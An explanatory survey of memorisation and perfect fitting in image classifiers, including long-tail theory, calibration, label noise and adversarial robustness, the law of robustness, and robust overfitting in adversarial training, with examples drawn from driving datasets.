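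In August 2026, Sterkenburg and colleagues objected that this account is incomplete. The classical guarantee is a theorem about classes of models, in which simplicity means low capacity. In the newer accounts, simplicity is a property of a single model, such as small parameters, smoothness or a short description. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem for individual models. They add that such measures depend on notation, since a model with a short description in one coding scheme may have a long one in another. In their view, the word "simplicity" makes these accounts seem to have mathematical support that they do not yet have.

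Some newer bounds come close to filling the gap, since they apply to individual networks and give meaningful limits on their error. But these bounds are tight only if the models that fit the data are also compressible in the chosen scheme. That is an assumption about the data, and it still leaves open why real images should suit the models that training prefers. Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss one proposal, that natural images have special statistical regularities which deep networks are good at finding. If so, benign overfitting on photographs does not guarantee benign overfitting on other kinds of data, such as radar returns, and engineers have to test for it on each kind.

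### Why memorising rare images can help

The explanations above concern why memorisation may do little harm. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that it can be necessary for the best accuracy. He starts from the fact that a class such as "bus" is a mixture of many types of image. A few types are common, while a great many are rare, and together the rare ones form what statisticians call a long tail. In SUN, a dataset of everyday scenes, the ways in which a bus or a person can be partly hidden follow this pattern. The argument then runs as follows:

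1. A training set drawn from a long-tailed distribution contains many types with only one example.
2. The other images may give no clue to that example's label, so the model can get it right only by memorising it.
3. If the type makes up about one in n of all images, where n is the size of the training set, memorising the example improves accuracy on similar new images. If the type is far rarer, the gain is negligible.
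4. A single example does not reveal which of these cases applies. To benefit from the useful examples, the model has to memorise the useless ones as well.

Feldman measures how far a training procedure memorises an image x with label y by comparing models trained with and without it:

mem(x) = P[correct on x, trained with x] − P[correct on x, trained without x].

A value near 1 means that the model gets the image right only if it was in the training set. He then proves a lower limit on the cost of leaving such examples unfitted:

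expected error ≥ lowest possible error + τ × (expected number of one-of-a-kind examples not fitted),

where τ depends only on n and on how common the types are. In his numerical example there are 50,000 types and 50,000 training examples, and the i-th most common type has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples, or 8,500, are the only one of their type, and each one the model fails to fit adds at least 0.47/50,000 to its error. With ten equally common classes, a model that ignores these examples still guesses a tenth of them correctly. The total cost is therefore about 8,500 × 0.9 × 0.47/50,000, or 7 percentage points, on top of a lowest possible error of about 15%.

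The argument also covers some wrong labels. The model should fit the recorded label of an image that is the only one of its type, because that label is usually still the best guess. But fitting a label is unnecessary and can do harm when the training set has hundreds of similar images with a different label. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey of this research, likewise limits the benefit of memorisation to data with little label noise.

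### Testing the long-tail theory

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on real images. They trained 2,000 networks on random 70% subsets of ImageNet and 4,000 on subsets of CIFAR-100, because retraining a network without each image in turn would have taken millions of runs. Each image was in some subsets and missing from others, so they could estimate its memorisation score by comparing the networks trained with it to those trained without it. The same comparison showed how much each training image helped with each test image.

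About 32% of ImageNet's training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of randomly chosen images lowered it by about 2.6. The memorised images were therefore somewhat more useful than average, even though some were mislabelled.

Feldman and Zhang then looked for pairs in which memorising one training image raised the chance of a correct answer on one test image by at least 15 percentage points. ImageNet had 1,641 such pairs, involving 1,462 test images, or 2.92% of the test set. As the theory predicts, 1,298 of those test images depended on a single training image. CIFAR-100 had 1,015 pairs, involving 888 test images. When they retrained without the training images in the CIFAR-100 pairs, accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52% overall and from 72.14% to 45.38% on the 888 affected test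 images, which account for nearly all of the overall loss.

Part of this benefit comes from flaws in the datasets. The pairs with the strongest influence, above 40 percentage points, were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. Memorising one image helps the model classify the other, as happens when neighbouring video frames are divided between the training and test sets. But more than 80% of the pairs had a weaker influence, and most of those showed different scenes that looked alike.

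More recent evidence is mixed. In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) gave every training image a second, random label and added a small output layer to predict it. The layer can succeed only if the network has stored something specific to each image. They then penalised the rest of the network whenever the layer succeeded. On ImageNet, the penalty raised the test accuracy of ViT-B/32, a transformer network, by 1.5 points to 68.5%. On CIFAR-100, it left the training accuracy of WideResNet-16-4 unchanged but lowered its test accuracy, even when the penalty was small.

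Label noise alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because Northcutt and colleagues found almost the same error rate in the two datasets. Becker and colleagues suggest that memorisation helps when the training set has too few examples from parts of the distribution. CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, while most ImageNet classes have more than a thousand. But the two experiments also used different networks, so they do not isolate the cause.

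### Rare objects on the road

Suppose a driving dataset has 50,000 images, including one of an overturned lorry and one of an ordinary lorry mislabelled "bus". A model with 98% training accuracy may misclassify the overturned lorry and correctly identify the ordinary one, which also counts as an error because of its label. The second error is harmless, because the model has learned the right answer from thousands of other lorry images, but the first may mean that the model fails on every overturned lorry.

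Stopping training early does not reliably separate wrong labels from unusual but correctly labelled examples. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) supports early stopping in theory by analysing a two-layer network that first fits the correctly labelled examples and only later memorises the wrong labels. But the analysis assumes that the correctly labelled examples share a signal. An overturned lorry may share little with other lorries, so the network may learn it as late as it learns the wrong labels.

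Failing on rare cases barely lowers a model's test accuracy. If overturned lorries appear in one image out of 50,000, failing on all of them lowers accuracy by only 0.002 percentage points, although the consequences on a motorway could be severe. Feldman and Zhang warn that any method that limits memorisation, including compressing a network to make it smaller, will reduce accuracy most on under-represented groups. Their experiments used general photographs, so the size of the effect may differ in driving data.

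The better response is to inspect the training images that the model still gets wrong. *APEX* (2026) explains that the tail mixes unusual but valid examples with noisy ones, and that only the uncertainty about the valid ones can be reduced. Engineers can correct the wrong labels and collect more images of the rare objects. A model trained on fifty overturned lorries can learn what they have in common instead of having to memorise one. According to *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025), memorised examples may also help with new combinations. For example, a model that has seen an overturned lorry and a snow-covered road separately might cope better when they appear together.

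### Accuracy can hold while confidence goes wrong

Long training can make a model's confidence scores too high without reducing its accuracy. Once a network classifies every training image correctly, it can keep lowering its loss by raising the score of the correct class, for instance from 0.95 to 0.999. The scores on new images also rise, including those for wrong answers.

If a two-class model is right on 95% of test images and always gives its chosen class a score of 0.95, its confidence matches its accuracy and its average test loss is about 0.20. If further training raises every score to 0.999 without changing any answer, accuracy stays at 95%, but the test loss rises to about 0.35 because the loss on each wrong answer rises from 3.0 to 6.9. An engineer who watched only the loss would mistake this overconfidence for a decline in object recognition, and accuracy alone would not reveal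 it. The published curves for the ImageNet run by Wen and colleagues show loss, so a rise in them would not by itself mean that accuracy fell.

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, observed this effect in a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100. Late in training its test loss rose while its test accuracy continued to improve. They recommended a simple correction called temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw outputs z by a constant T before converting them to scores:

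p_k = exp(z_k/T) / Σⱼ exp(z_j/T).

Engineers choose T on validation data. A value above 1 lowers the confidence without changing which class scores highest, so accuracy stays the same. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) found in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that several newer image classifiers were more accurate and better calibrated than the older ones, so overconfidence, though common, is not inevitable. In a detector, overconfidence lets more false detections through to the tracker.

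### Large networks and fine-tuning

Many large networks never reach 100% training accuracy. In the 2026 experiments by Becker and colleagues, ViT-B/32 levelled off at about 93% on ImageNet, even with no limit set on training accuracy. The extra output layer could still predict about 70% of the random labels, so the network had memorised much of the dataset. Becker and colleagues suggest that it may have lacked the capacity to memorise the rest. Training accuracy below 100% therefore does not show that a network has avoided memorisation.

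Many large pretrained models have no training accuracy in the usual sense, because developers trained them to match images with captions or on other tasks without class labels. Training accuracy becomes meaningful when engineers fine-tune such a model, which means training it further on their own smaller labelled dataset.

Fine-tuning makes a perfect fit easier because there are fewer images to fit. A network that levels off at 93% training accuracy on more than a million images may well reach 100% on 5,000 images of road signs. Wen and colleagues' results suggest that having many parameters per image reduces the harm from wrong labels, but they trained their networks from scratch, and a pretrained network may behave differently.

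## Does fitting every training label make a model easier to fool?

Fitting every training label can make a model easier to fool, and the evidence is clearest when some labels are wrong. Robust accuracy can fall while clean accuracy stays high, so a test on ordinary images may not reveal the problem. The proofs of this effect rely on assumptions that photographs may not meet. In experiments, the size of the effect depends on which labels are wrong and how large the network is.

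### How a wrong label endangers its neighbours

If a training image of a cyclist is labelled "pedestrian", a model with 100% training accuracy calls it a pedestrian. An attacker can then take a similar image that the model correctly recognises as a cyclist and cause an error by shifting it towards the mislabelled one. If such labelling mistakes are scattered through the training set, most new images may have a mislabelled image close by.

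Sanyal and colleagues turned this idea into a theorem. It assumes that the images lie in k small clusters, that each cluster fits inside a ball of radius ρ and contains a single class, and that each holds at least a share c/k of all images. Every training label is wrong with probability η. If the training set has at least

m = (k / (ηc)) × ln(k/δ)

images, then with probability at least 1 − δ the following holds for every model that fits all the labels. Its adversarial error, for perturbations of size 2ρ, is at least the share of images that lie in the clusters.

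With 100 equally likely clusters that cover all images, 1% wrong labels and δ = 1%, the formula gives 10,000 × ln(10,000), or about 92,000 images. The proof takes four steps:

1. A random training image falls in a given cluster with probability 1/100 and has a wrong label with probability 1/100, so both happen with probability 1/10,000.
2. The chance that none of the 92,000 images is a mislabelled member of that cluster is (1 − 1/10,000)^92,000, or about 1/10,000.
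3. There are 100 clusters, so the chance that at least one of them has no mislabelled image is at most about 1%.
4. Any two images in a cluster are at most 2ρ apart. Since the model fits the wrong label, every image in the cluster has a wrongly classified point within 2ρ.

There is therefore a 99% probability that robust accuracy at that perturbation size is 0%. Clean accuracy can still be 100%, because a model could give the right answer everywhere except at the mislabelled training images. The effect still occurs with cleaner labels, but it takes more images. At 0.1% wrong labels, reaching the same probability takes about 921,000 images.

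### Experiments with handwritten digits

Sanyal and colleagues first tested the idea on an artificial task. They took one image of a 0 and one of a 1 from MNIST, made 4,000 training images by adding random pixel noise to them, and swapped some of the labels. They then trained a small network until it fitted every label, where possible. With strong pixel noise, test error stayed very close to zero over a range of label-noise rates while adversarial error jumped. With weak pixel noise, the copies were too alike for the network to memorise the wrong labels, and both errors stayed low.

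Most of the altered images that fooled the network ended up close to mislabelled training images in its internal representation, as the theorem predicts. Far fewer attacks succeeded after 20 iterations, when the network had fitted the correct labels but not the wrong ones, than after 160, when it had fitted everything. On the full MNIST dataset, adversarial error again rose sharply with label noise, while ordinary test error rose much more slowly.

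### Does the argument reach photographs?

In *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (Paleka and Sanyal, 2022), one of the theorem's original authors and a colleague call its assumptions about the clusters "extremely strong". They see no clear reason why such clusters should exist even in MNIST or CIFAR-10. Their own version drops the clusters. It takes any bounded region that holds a share μ of the images and counts the number N of balls of radius ρ/2 needed to cover it. With at least

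m = (8N / (μη)) × ln(2N/δ)

training images, the adversarial error at size ρ is at least μ/4.

The difficulty is that N is very large, since it multiplies with every added pixel. For MNIST's 784 pixels and perturbations of 0.2 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, Paleka and Sanyal estimate that m would have to be about 10^784. A better proof could not lower this requirement for all models and all data, because they construct a case in which a model fits every noisy label and remains robust. In that case, the inputs lie far apart on a high-dimensional sphere, so the exceptions the model makes to fit noisy labels affect almost no other inputs.

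Real networks become vulnerable with only tens of thousands of images, so the theorem cannot fully explain this. Paleka and Sanyal suggest that networks fit a wrong label by changing their predictions over an unnecessarily large region. In their illustration, all real data lie on a line. The model fits a single mislabelled point, but the region where it predicts the wrong label widens just above the line. Ordinary test inputs stay on the line and miss the wide part, while an attacker can reach it by moving many correctly classified points slightly upward.

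The kind of labelling mistake also affects robustness. Paleka and Sanyal trained ResNet34 networks to fit a version of CIFAR-10 relabelled by people, who got about 9% of the labels wrong. These networks were almost as robust as those trained on clean labels. Uniformly random errors at the same rate did more damage, as they also did on CIFAR-100 with about 40% of the labels wrong. Human errors probably do less damage because people tend to mislabel unusual images, which have few close neighbours. On this evidence, a software fault that scrambles 9% of the labels would harm robustness more than annotators who get 9% wrong.

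### Why robust training leaves some images unfitted

Adversarial training fits fewer wrong labels than ordinary training. Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of MNIST and trained two networks. The ordinarily trained network reached 100% training accuracy, while the adversarially trained one failed to fit the labels of 997 training images, 994 of which had random labels.

The second network still fitted most of the wrong labels. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so about 9,000 received random labels, and roughly 8,100 of those would have been wrong. The network missed 994 of the wrong labels and fitted the other seven in eight or so. The experiment therefore shows only that most of the images robust training fails to fit are mislabelled.

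With photographs, robust training also makes a model misclassify many unaltered images that it would otherwise get right. Sanyal and colleagues report the following results for ResNet-50 on unaltered CIFAR-10 images. The perturbation size is the Euclidean length of the whole change to an image, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Perturbation size in training | Clean accuracy | Training accuracy |
|---|---|---|
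| 0 (ordinary training) | 95.25% | 99.98% |
| 0.25 | 92.77% | 97.23% |
| 1.0 | 81.62% | 86.03% |

At the largest size, the model misses about 7,000 of the 50,000 training images. Only around half a percent of CIFAR-10's labels are wrong, so nearly all of the missed images must have correct labels. Clean accuracy falls almost as far as training accuracy, and the gap between them stays between 4.4 and 4.8 points. This model is the worst of the three on new unaltered images, so its 86% training accuracy alone should not be taken as a sign of less overfitting.

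Adversarial training requires the model to give the recorded label to an image and to everything within the permitted distance of it. If a mislabelled image has many correctly labelled neighbours, these requirements conflict, and the model lowers its total loss by fitting the majority. An unusual but correctly labelled image, such as a dog that looks like a cat, creates the same conflict, and adversarial training has no way to distinguish it from a mislabelled one.

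Sanyal and colleagues support this with the memorisation scores of Feldman and Zhang, which are high for images unlike the rest of their class. The training images that robust models misclassified had higher scores than the average for their class. Some of these images closely resembled a test image that the robust model also misclassified, although an ordinary model classified both correctly. In a simpler experiment, the data points lay inside circles of different sizes. Ordinary training classified every circle correctly but left very narrow margins around many of them, while adversarial training left wide margins around the large circles and ignored the small ones. Rare objects in a driving dataset, such as overturned lorries, would correspond to the small circles.

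### The law of robustness

The size of a network limits how robust a perfect fit can be. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, measure a model's sensitivity by its Lipschitz constant, the largest change in output per unit of change in the input:

Lip(f) = the largest value of |f(x) − f(x′)| / ‖x − x′‖.

If a model outputs 0.8 for an image and its decision changes at 0, an attacker has to move the image by at least 0.8/Lip(f), where Lip(f) is the model's Lipschitz constant. This minimum distance is 0.8 if the constant is 1 and 0.08 if it is 10.

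The law applies to models that fit the training data below the noise level σ², which is the part of the squared error that comes from random labels. If labels are coded −1 and +1 and 2% are wrong, σ² is 4 × 0.02 × 0.98, or about 0.08. No model can have a lower average error on new data with the same noise, so a model whose training error is clearly lower has fitted some of the noise. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the law says that if the training error is at most σ² − ε, then with high probability

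Lip(f) ≥ (ε/σ) × √(nd/p),

where n is the number of training images, d the number of values in each image and p the number of parameters. The proof, in outline, uses random labels of −1 and +1:

1. Pick one function f, with Lipschitz constant L, before looking at the data. In many high-dimensional distributions, such a function returns nearly the same value for almost every input if L is small. This property is called isoperimetry. It means that f cannot often output both −1 and +1, and at least one of the two has a probability below about exp(−d/L²).
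2. To fit n labels of both kinds, f has to produce its improbable value again and again. The chance of this is at most about exp(−nd/L²).
3. A network with p parameters can represent infinitely many functions, but about e^p of them are enough to approximate the rest. The chance that any of them fits the labels is at most about exp(p − nd/L²).
4. That chance is tiny unless L² is at least about nd/p, so L has to be at least about √(nd/p).

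CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 values each, so nd is about 154 million. √(nd/p) is then about 10 for a network with 1.5 million parameters and about 1 for a network with 150 million. The formula omits constants, so only the comparison is meaningful, and it shows that a hundred times as many parameters lowers the minimum sensitivity tenfold. The larger network may still be far more sensitive than its minimum, since the law does not guarantee that training will find a smooth solution.

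Bubeck and Sellke also note that stopping training once the error reaches the noise level could avoid the bound, so a smaller network might be robust. This is direct theoretical support for stopping short of a perfect fit, and experiments on robust overfitting also support it. But if the labels are perfectly predictable, the noise level σ² is zero, no model's error can fall below it, and the law sets no limit. Training a large network and compressing it into a smaller one, which is attractive for a vehicle's onboard computer, does not avoid the bound.

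### Which of the law's assumptions hold for images?

Real images may not satisfy isoperimetry. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, drop that assumption and prove a weaker bound of order √(n/p) for any data in a bounded region. For the two CIFAR-10 networks above, this bound is about 0.18 and 0.02 instead of 10 and 1. A robust fit might then need only about as many parameters as images. They point out that a network with a million parameters can fit CIFAR-10 robustly, although nd is 154 million.

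That example does not refute the original law, because Bubeck and Sellke expect d to be an effective dimension, the number of independent ways in which realistic images vary, which is far smaller than the number of pixels. They cite estimates of slightly more than 10 for MNIST and about 40 for ImageNet. An effective dimension of 20 would reduce CIFAR-10's nd to a million. But nobody knows the right value, so engineers cannot yet use the law to work out how many parameters a particular camera model needs. Bubeck and Sellke estimated 10 to 100 billion parameters for ImageNet, but called the exercise highly speculative.

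Wu and colleagues also prove a bound of order n^(1/d) that holds however many parameters a model has, so very large datasets make a smooth fit impossible. For n = 50,000 images and d = 3,072, n^(1/d) is 1.004, which is no real constraint. With the same number of images and an effective dimension of 10, it would be about 3.

Two recent results narrow the gap between the law of robustness and practice. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) shows that the law holds under a weaker form of isoperimetry, though the bound loosens when a model's complexity far exceeds the number of images. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) removes a limit on parameter size for common two-layer networks. The limit is necessary for three-layer networks, because Bubeck and Sellke found some with unlimited parameters that violate the law.

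Another problem is that the law concerns numerical outputs, while a classifier outputs a class. Multiplying all of a classifier's scores by ten raises their Lipschitz constant tenfold without changing any decisions. In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) therefore measure robustness by the average distance from an image to the nearest point where the decision changes. Under isoperimetry, they prove that a classifier with about as many parameters as images cannot both fit noisy labels perfectly and keep this distance large. It needs about nd parameters to do both.

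Their experiments are the closest this theory comes to vision models. They trained networks of different widths to at least 99% training accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the average distance grew with width. Networks with nearly the same training accuracy can therefore differ in robustness. But the fully connected networks reached only about 50% test accuracy on CIFAR-10, so the trend may not carry over unchanged to the much more accurate networks used in vehicles.

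The law also doesn't cover robust accuracy on new images, which is what matters on the road. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) partly connects the two by proving that a sufficiently smooth model that fits its training data below the noise level must have a higher error on perturbed test data than on perturbed training data. Part of that difference is noise in the test labels, which no model can predict. Still, the result makes a good robust score on the training images weak evidence of robustness elsewhere.

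### When more data makes a perfect fit worse

A perfect fit can also harm models that estimate a number, such as the distance to the car ahead. Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, study models that match every recorded value to within a tolerance δ. They assume that the true function is smooth, that the recorded values contain random noise, and that the inputs are spread over the whole of a d-dimensional cube. Without an attack, the best models with a perfect fit improve with more data as fast as the best models of any kind. If an attacker can move each input x by a distance r, the tolerance adds a cost of

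the average over x of E[max (|ξᵢ| − δ)₊²],

where the maximum runs over the training points within r of x, ξᵢ is the noise in the value recorded at point i, and the subscript + replaces negative numbers with zero.

The attacker only needs to move the input to the training point within reach that has the noisiest value, because the model returns almost exactly that value there. Suppose the recorded distances have normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 metre, and the model fits them perfectly. The noise the attacker can exploit averages 0.8 metres with one training point in reach, 1.9 metres with 10 and 2.7 metres with 100. Peng and Yang call this the curse of sample size. A model that averages over neighbouring points benefits from the extra data, because the noise cancels out.

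Their simulations show both effects. As the training set grew from 80 to 300 points, the error under attack of one method that fits the training data perfectly rose from 1.23 to 2.25, while that of a smoothing method fell from 0.19 to 0.12. They also trained a neural network to predict cars' fuel consumption from weight and horsepower. Between epochs 30 and 1,000, its ordinary test error rose by 14%, from 0.595 to 0.681, but its error under attack more than doubled, from 1.31 to 3.04. The best time to stop training was epoch 20 for resistance to attack and epoch 30 for ordinary error.

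Peng and Yang conclude that no network that fits its data this closely can achieve the best possible robustness, whatever its design. But the theorem has little direct bearing on images. The harm becomes severe when the attack size r reaches about n^(−1/d), for n training examples with d input values each, because most inputs are then within r of a training point. With 300 cars and two inputs, that distance is about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 50,000 images of 3,072 values, it is about 0.996, almost the full brightness range of a pixel, while attacks on CIFAR-10 usually change each pixel by at most 0.03. Photographs are also not spread evenly over all possible pixel values. In their fuel experiment, Peng and Yang found that the error under attack grew less when they used all the available inputs.

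### Harm without wrong labels

Cleaning the labels does not remove every reason to avoid a perfect fit. Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021), in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, prove this for linear regression with more input values than training examples. The true answer depends on a single direction in the input space, and the attacker may move an input only in directions that leave the true answer unchanged. The model's error then has two parts. The parallel error A measures how far the model misjudges the direction that matters, and the orthogonal error B measures how much it responds to directions that do not. Without an attack, the expected squared error is A + B. With an attack of size ε it is

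A + (1 + ε²)B + √((8ε²/π) × B(A + B)).

B therefore adds more to the error under attack. With twice as many input values as examples, the perfect fit with the smallest parameters has A and B both equal to about 0.25. Its error is 0.50 without an attack and 0.77 with an attack of size 0.4. Shrinking all its parameters by a fifth breaks the perfect fit, raises A to 0.36 and lowers B to 0.16. The error without an attack rises slightly, to 0.52, but the error under attack falls to 0.73. Weight decay works in a similar way, so some of it can improve robustness even when it doesn't improve clean accuracy.

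Donhauser and colleagues found a related effect in an adversarially trained linear classifier. Both weight decay and early stopping improved its accuracy with and without an attack. These results assume normally distributed inputs and a linear rule, a much simpler setting than a detector on a car. The nearest evidence from images comes from shallow networks trained to distinguish the digits 1 and 3, after the researchers had removed doubtful images. Stopping training early gave these networks higher robust accuracy than training them to the end.

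Sanyal and colleagues likewise found that removing wrong labels is not enough to make a model robust. Ordinary training tends to draw simple boundaries between classes, which can separate the training images correctly and still pass very close to many of them. Training on more detailed labels helped. A ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100's 100 detailed classes, with its outputs then combined into the dataset's broader categories, had a lower adversarial error than one trained directly on the broad categories, at every perturbation size tested.

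## Why is training for robustness stopped early?

Engineers stop adversarial training early because robust accuracy on new images often peaks partway through and then falls, even as the network gets better at perturbed training images. Clean accuracy may hardly change during this decline. With enough synthetic training images, the decline almost disappears and stopping early makes little difference.

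### How adversarial training works

Ordinary training lowers the loss on each training image as it stands. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the worst version of the image that an attacker could make within a limit ε:

min_θ Σᵢ max_{‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε} [−log p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ + δᵢ)],

where δᵢ is the perturbation added to image xᵢ. The inner maximisation looks for the most harmful perturbation, and the outer minimisation adjusts the parameters θ to withstand it. Finding the exact maximum is impractical for a deep network, so the training program usually approximates it with a method called projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a random perturbation within the limit and repeats the step

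δ ← clip(δ + α × sign(∇ₓ loss), −ε, ε).

The gradient ∇ₓ loss gives, for each pixel value, the direction of change that raises the loss. Taking only its sign moves every value by the same amount α, and the clip function cuts back any change larger than ε.

A common set-up for CIFAR-10 uses an α of 2 brightness levels, an ε of 8 and ten PGD steps per image. Suppose a pixel's original value is 120 and its current perturbation is +5. If brightening the pixel raises the loss, the next step changes the perturbation to +7. Another step in the same direction would make it +9, but the clip function limits it to +8, so the pixel stops at 128. After the tenth step, the program updates the network's parameters using the perturbed image and the original label. Each PGD step takes about as much computation as an ordinary parameter update, so this training takes roughly eleven times as much computation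 as ordinary training.

### Robust overfitting

In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) ran adversarial training well past its best point on four datasets. The table gives the share of test images the networks misclassified, first at the epoch with the lowest error on perturbed images and then at the end of training.

| Dataset | Limit ε | Perturbed, best epoch | Perturbed, end | Unaltered, best epoch | Unaltered, end |
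|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8 | 39.0% | 45.6% | 10.2% | 10.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 13.9% | 13.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 47.3% | 45.9% |
| ImageNet | 4 | 62.7% | 85.5% | 37.0% | 50.5% |

On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy peaked shortly after epoch 100 of 200, when the learning rate was first cut. It then fell by 8.2 points while clean accuracy rose by half a point, so an engineer who chose the final network for its clean accuracy would have given up much of the robustness. The ImageNet figures come from further training of networks that other researchers had published, and the final figures are less certain because the error varied widely between epochs.

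Rice and colleagues call this decline robust overfitting. It also changed how researchers compared training methods. TRADES, a variant that trains on unaltered images and penalises any change in the network's output under perturbation, had reported an error of 43.4% on perturbed CIFAR-10 images, which was widely seen as a substantial advance. Under the same attack, plain adversarial training had an error of 42.3% at its best epoch, while TRADES got much worse when it ran to the end. Early stopping could match the gains of nearly all the newer methods of the time.

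Those comparisons used the test set to pick the best epoch, so Rice and colleagues also trained a smaller network and chose its epoch using 1,000 images held back from training. Its error was 46.9%, almost the same as the 46.7% at the best epoch on the test set.

Other standard ways to reduce overfitting did worse than early stopping. When the smaller network trained to the end, its error was 55.2% with the best setting of weight decay and 48.8% with Cutout, which blanks out part of each image. Only combining early stopping with 500,000 extra images labelled by an ordinary classifier clearly improved on early stopping alone, cutting the error to 40.2%.

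### Why ordinary training is different

Longer runs of ordinary training usually do little harm unless the labels are noisy. In adversarial training, however, Rice and colleagues found that longer runs did harm at every network width they tried. Wider networks were still more robust, both at their best epoch and at the end of training, so Rice and colleagues concluded that robust overfitting and double descent were separate effects.

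Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, came to a different conclusion by training for much longer. In a fairly large network, error on perturbed CIFAR-10 images began to fall again after about 1,000 epochs. In a medium-sized network the error rose but did not fall again, and in a small one it never rose. This is double descent over training time, with robust overfitting as its first half. The second descent is of little practical use when training is planned for only 200 epochs.

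### Explanations

**Label noise from the perturbation.** Dong, Liu and Shang argue that the perturbation makes an image more ambiguous, so the label copied from the original is too certain. If a perturbed cyclist should count as a cyclist with probability 0.9, labelling all such images "cyclist" is equivalent to having about 10% wrong labels. Under assumptions about how smoothly the label probabilities vary, they prove that

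share of wrong labels ≥ (ε/2) × (1 − q) × s − corrections,

where q is the average probability of the recorded label on the original images and s depends on the shape of the label probabilities around each image. The noise should therefore grow with the size of the perturbation and with the ambiguity of the original data. In their experiments, robust overfitting did become weaker with smaller perturbations and with clearer images.

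They also separated the effect of the labels from the rest of adversarial training. They perturbed 5,000 CIFAR-10 images once and trained on the resulting fixed dataset in the ordinary way. The network still overfitted when the perturbations were large. It did not overfit on images with random pixel noise, even at a radius of 80 brightness steps, so altering the images is not enough to cause the problem. The weak point of the argument is its notion of a true label, since a person would usually give a perturbed image the same label as the original. For real images, the proof assumes that an adversarially trained network's predictions are close to the true probabilities.

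In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) attribute the need for early stopping to a subset of hard training images. These images lie close to the boundary between two classes, and a network can label their perturbed versions confidently only by memorising them. The difficulty ranking of the training images was similar across two separately trained networks (rank correlation 0.85), so the difficulty is not an accident of one training run.

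Lee and Chung (2026) identified such a subset in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*. For each of four network designs, they trained 60 networks using six different methods and found the images that all 60 got wrong when each network's robust accuracy was highest. There were 8,979 such images for the small MobileNet-V2, 5,217 for ResNet-18 and 1,559 for the large WRN-34-10. Bad labels cannot explain most of the small network's failures, because the larger networks learned many of the same images. In Lee and Chung's theoretical model, a network that cannot represent the real features of an image fits its random details instead, and these eventually outweigh what the network has learned from other images. This matters for vehicles because small networks are better suited to their onboard computers.

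In *On the Over-Memorization During Natural, Robust and Catastrophic Overfitting*, Lin, Han and colleagues (2023) found that networks suddenly began classifying many more training images with high confidence as overfitting set in. This happened in both ordinary and adversarial training. Removing the high-confidence images from further training reduced the overfitting.

Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) argue in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* that late in training the network stops using features that several classes share. Wheels, for example, help to distinguish a car from a bird or a frog, but they also raise the score for "truck". Early in training the benefit outweighs this drawback. Later, when the loss is already low, the network can reduce it further by ignoring wheels and relying on features that only cars have. If an attack then disturbs those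 features, the network has fewer others for recognising the car.

To test this, Wei and colleagues measured how far a network relied on the same features for different classes. Over 200 epochs, this overlap grew until epoch 108, when robust accuracy peaked, then shrank markedly. In one example, the network at its best epoch used the whole car, including a wheel, while the final network used only the roof and misclassified the image under attack. The evidence is a correlation, supported by a proof for artificial data, so the loss of shared features could be a symptom of memorisation rather than its cause.

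The explanations are compatible, and they all fit two of the main observations, that larger perturbations make robust overfitting worse and that less certain labels make it milder. The fixed-dataset experiment is the best evidence for a cause because it reproduced the overfitting without adversarial training. Lee and Chung's results help explain why the harm also depends on network size.

### Which remedies work

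Several remedies replace the fully certain label with a softer one. Distillation trains a network partly on the predictions of another network, the teacher. Temporal ensembling penalises a network for moving away from the running average of its own earlier predictions for the same image. Weight averaging works on the parameters instead, keeping a running average such as

θ_avg ← 0.995 × θ_avg + 0.005 × θ,

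and using θ_avg as the finished network. Dong, Xu and colleagues compared these methods on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18. They measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that is harder to withstand than PGD alone.

| Method | Robust accuracy, best epoch | Robust accuracy, end |
|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 47.74% | 41.84% |
| With label smoothing | 49.02% | 44.39% |
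| With temporal ensembling | 50.59% | 49.62% |
| With distillation and weight averaging | 50.42% | 49.83% |

The last two methods nearly remove the decline and also raise the peak by almost 3 points, which early stopping cannot do. Dong, Liu and Shang had similar success with a form of distillation that sets the softness of the labels automatically. It reduced the drop between the best and last epochs from 5.93 points to 0.25.

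Distillation can also worsen robust overfitting. Lee and Chung found that a teacher taken from the best epoch of an earlier run reduced it, while one taken from the last epoch increased it. Even a very robust teacher can do harm if it is confident about images that the smaller network cannot learn, so Lee and Chung recommend choosing a teacher that is uncertain about those images.

*Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021) reports that robust accuracy kept rising throughout training when weight averaging was combined with CutMix, a data augmentation that replaces part of one image with part of another. Robust overfitting remained with Cutout.

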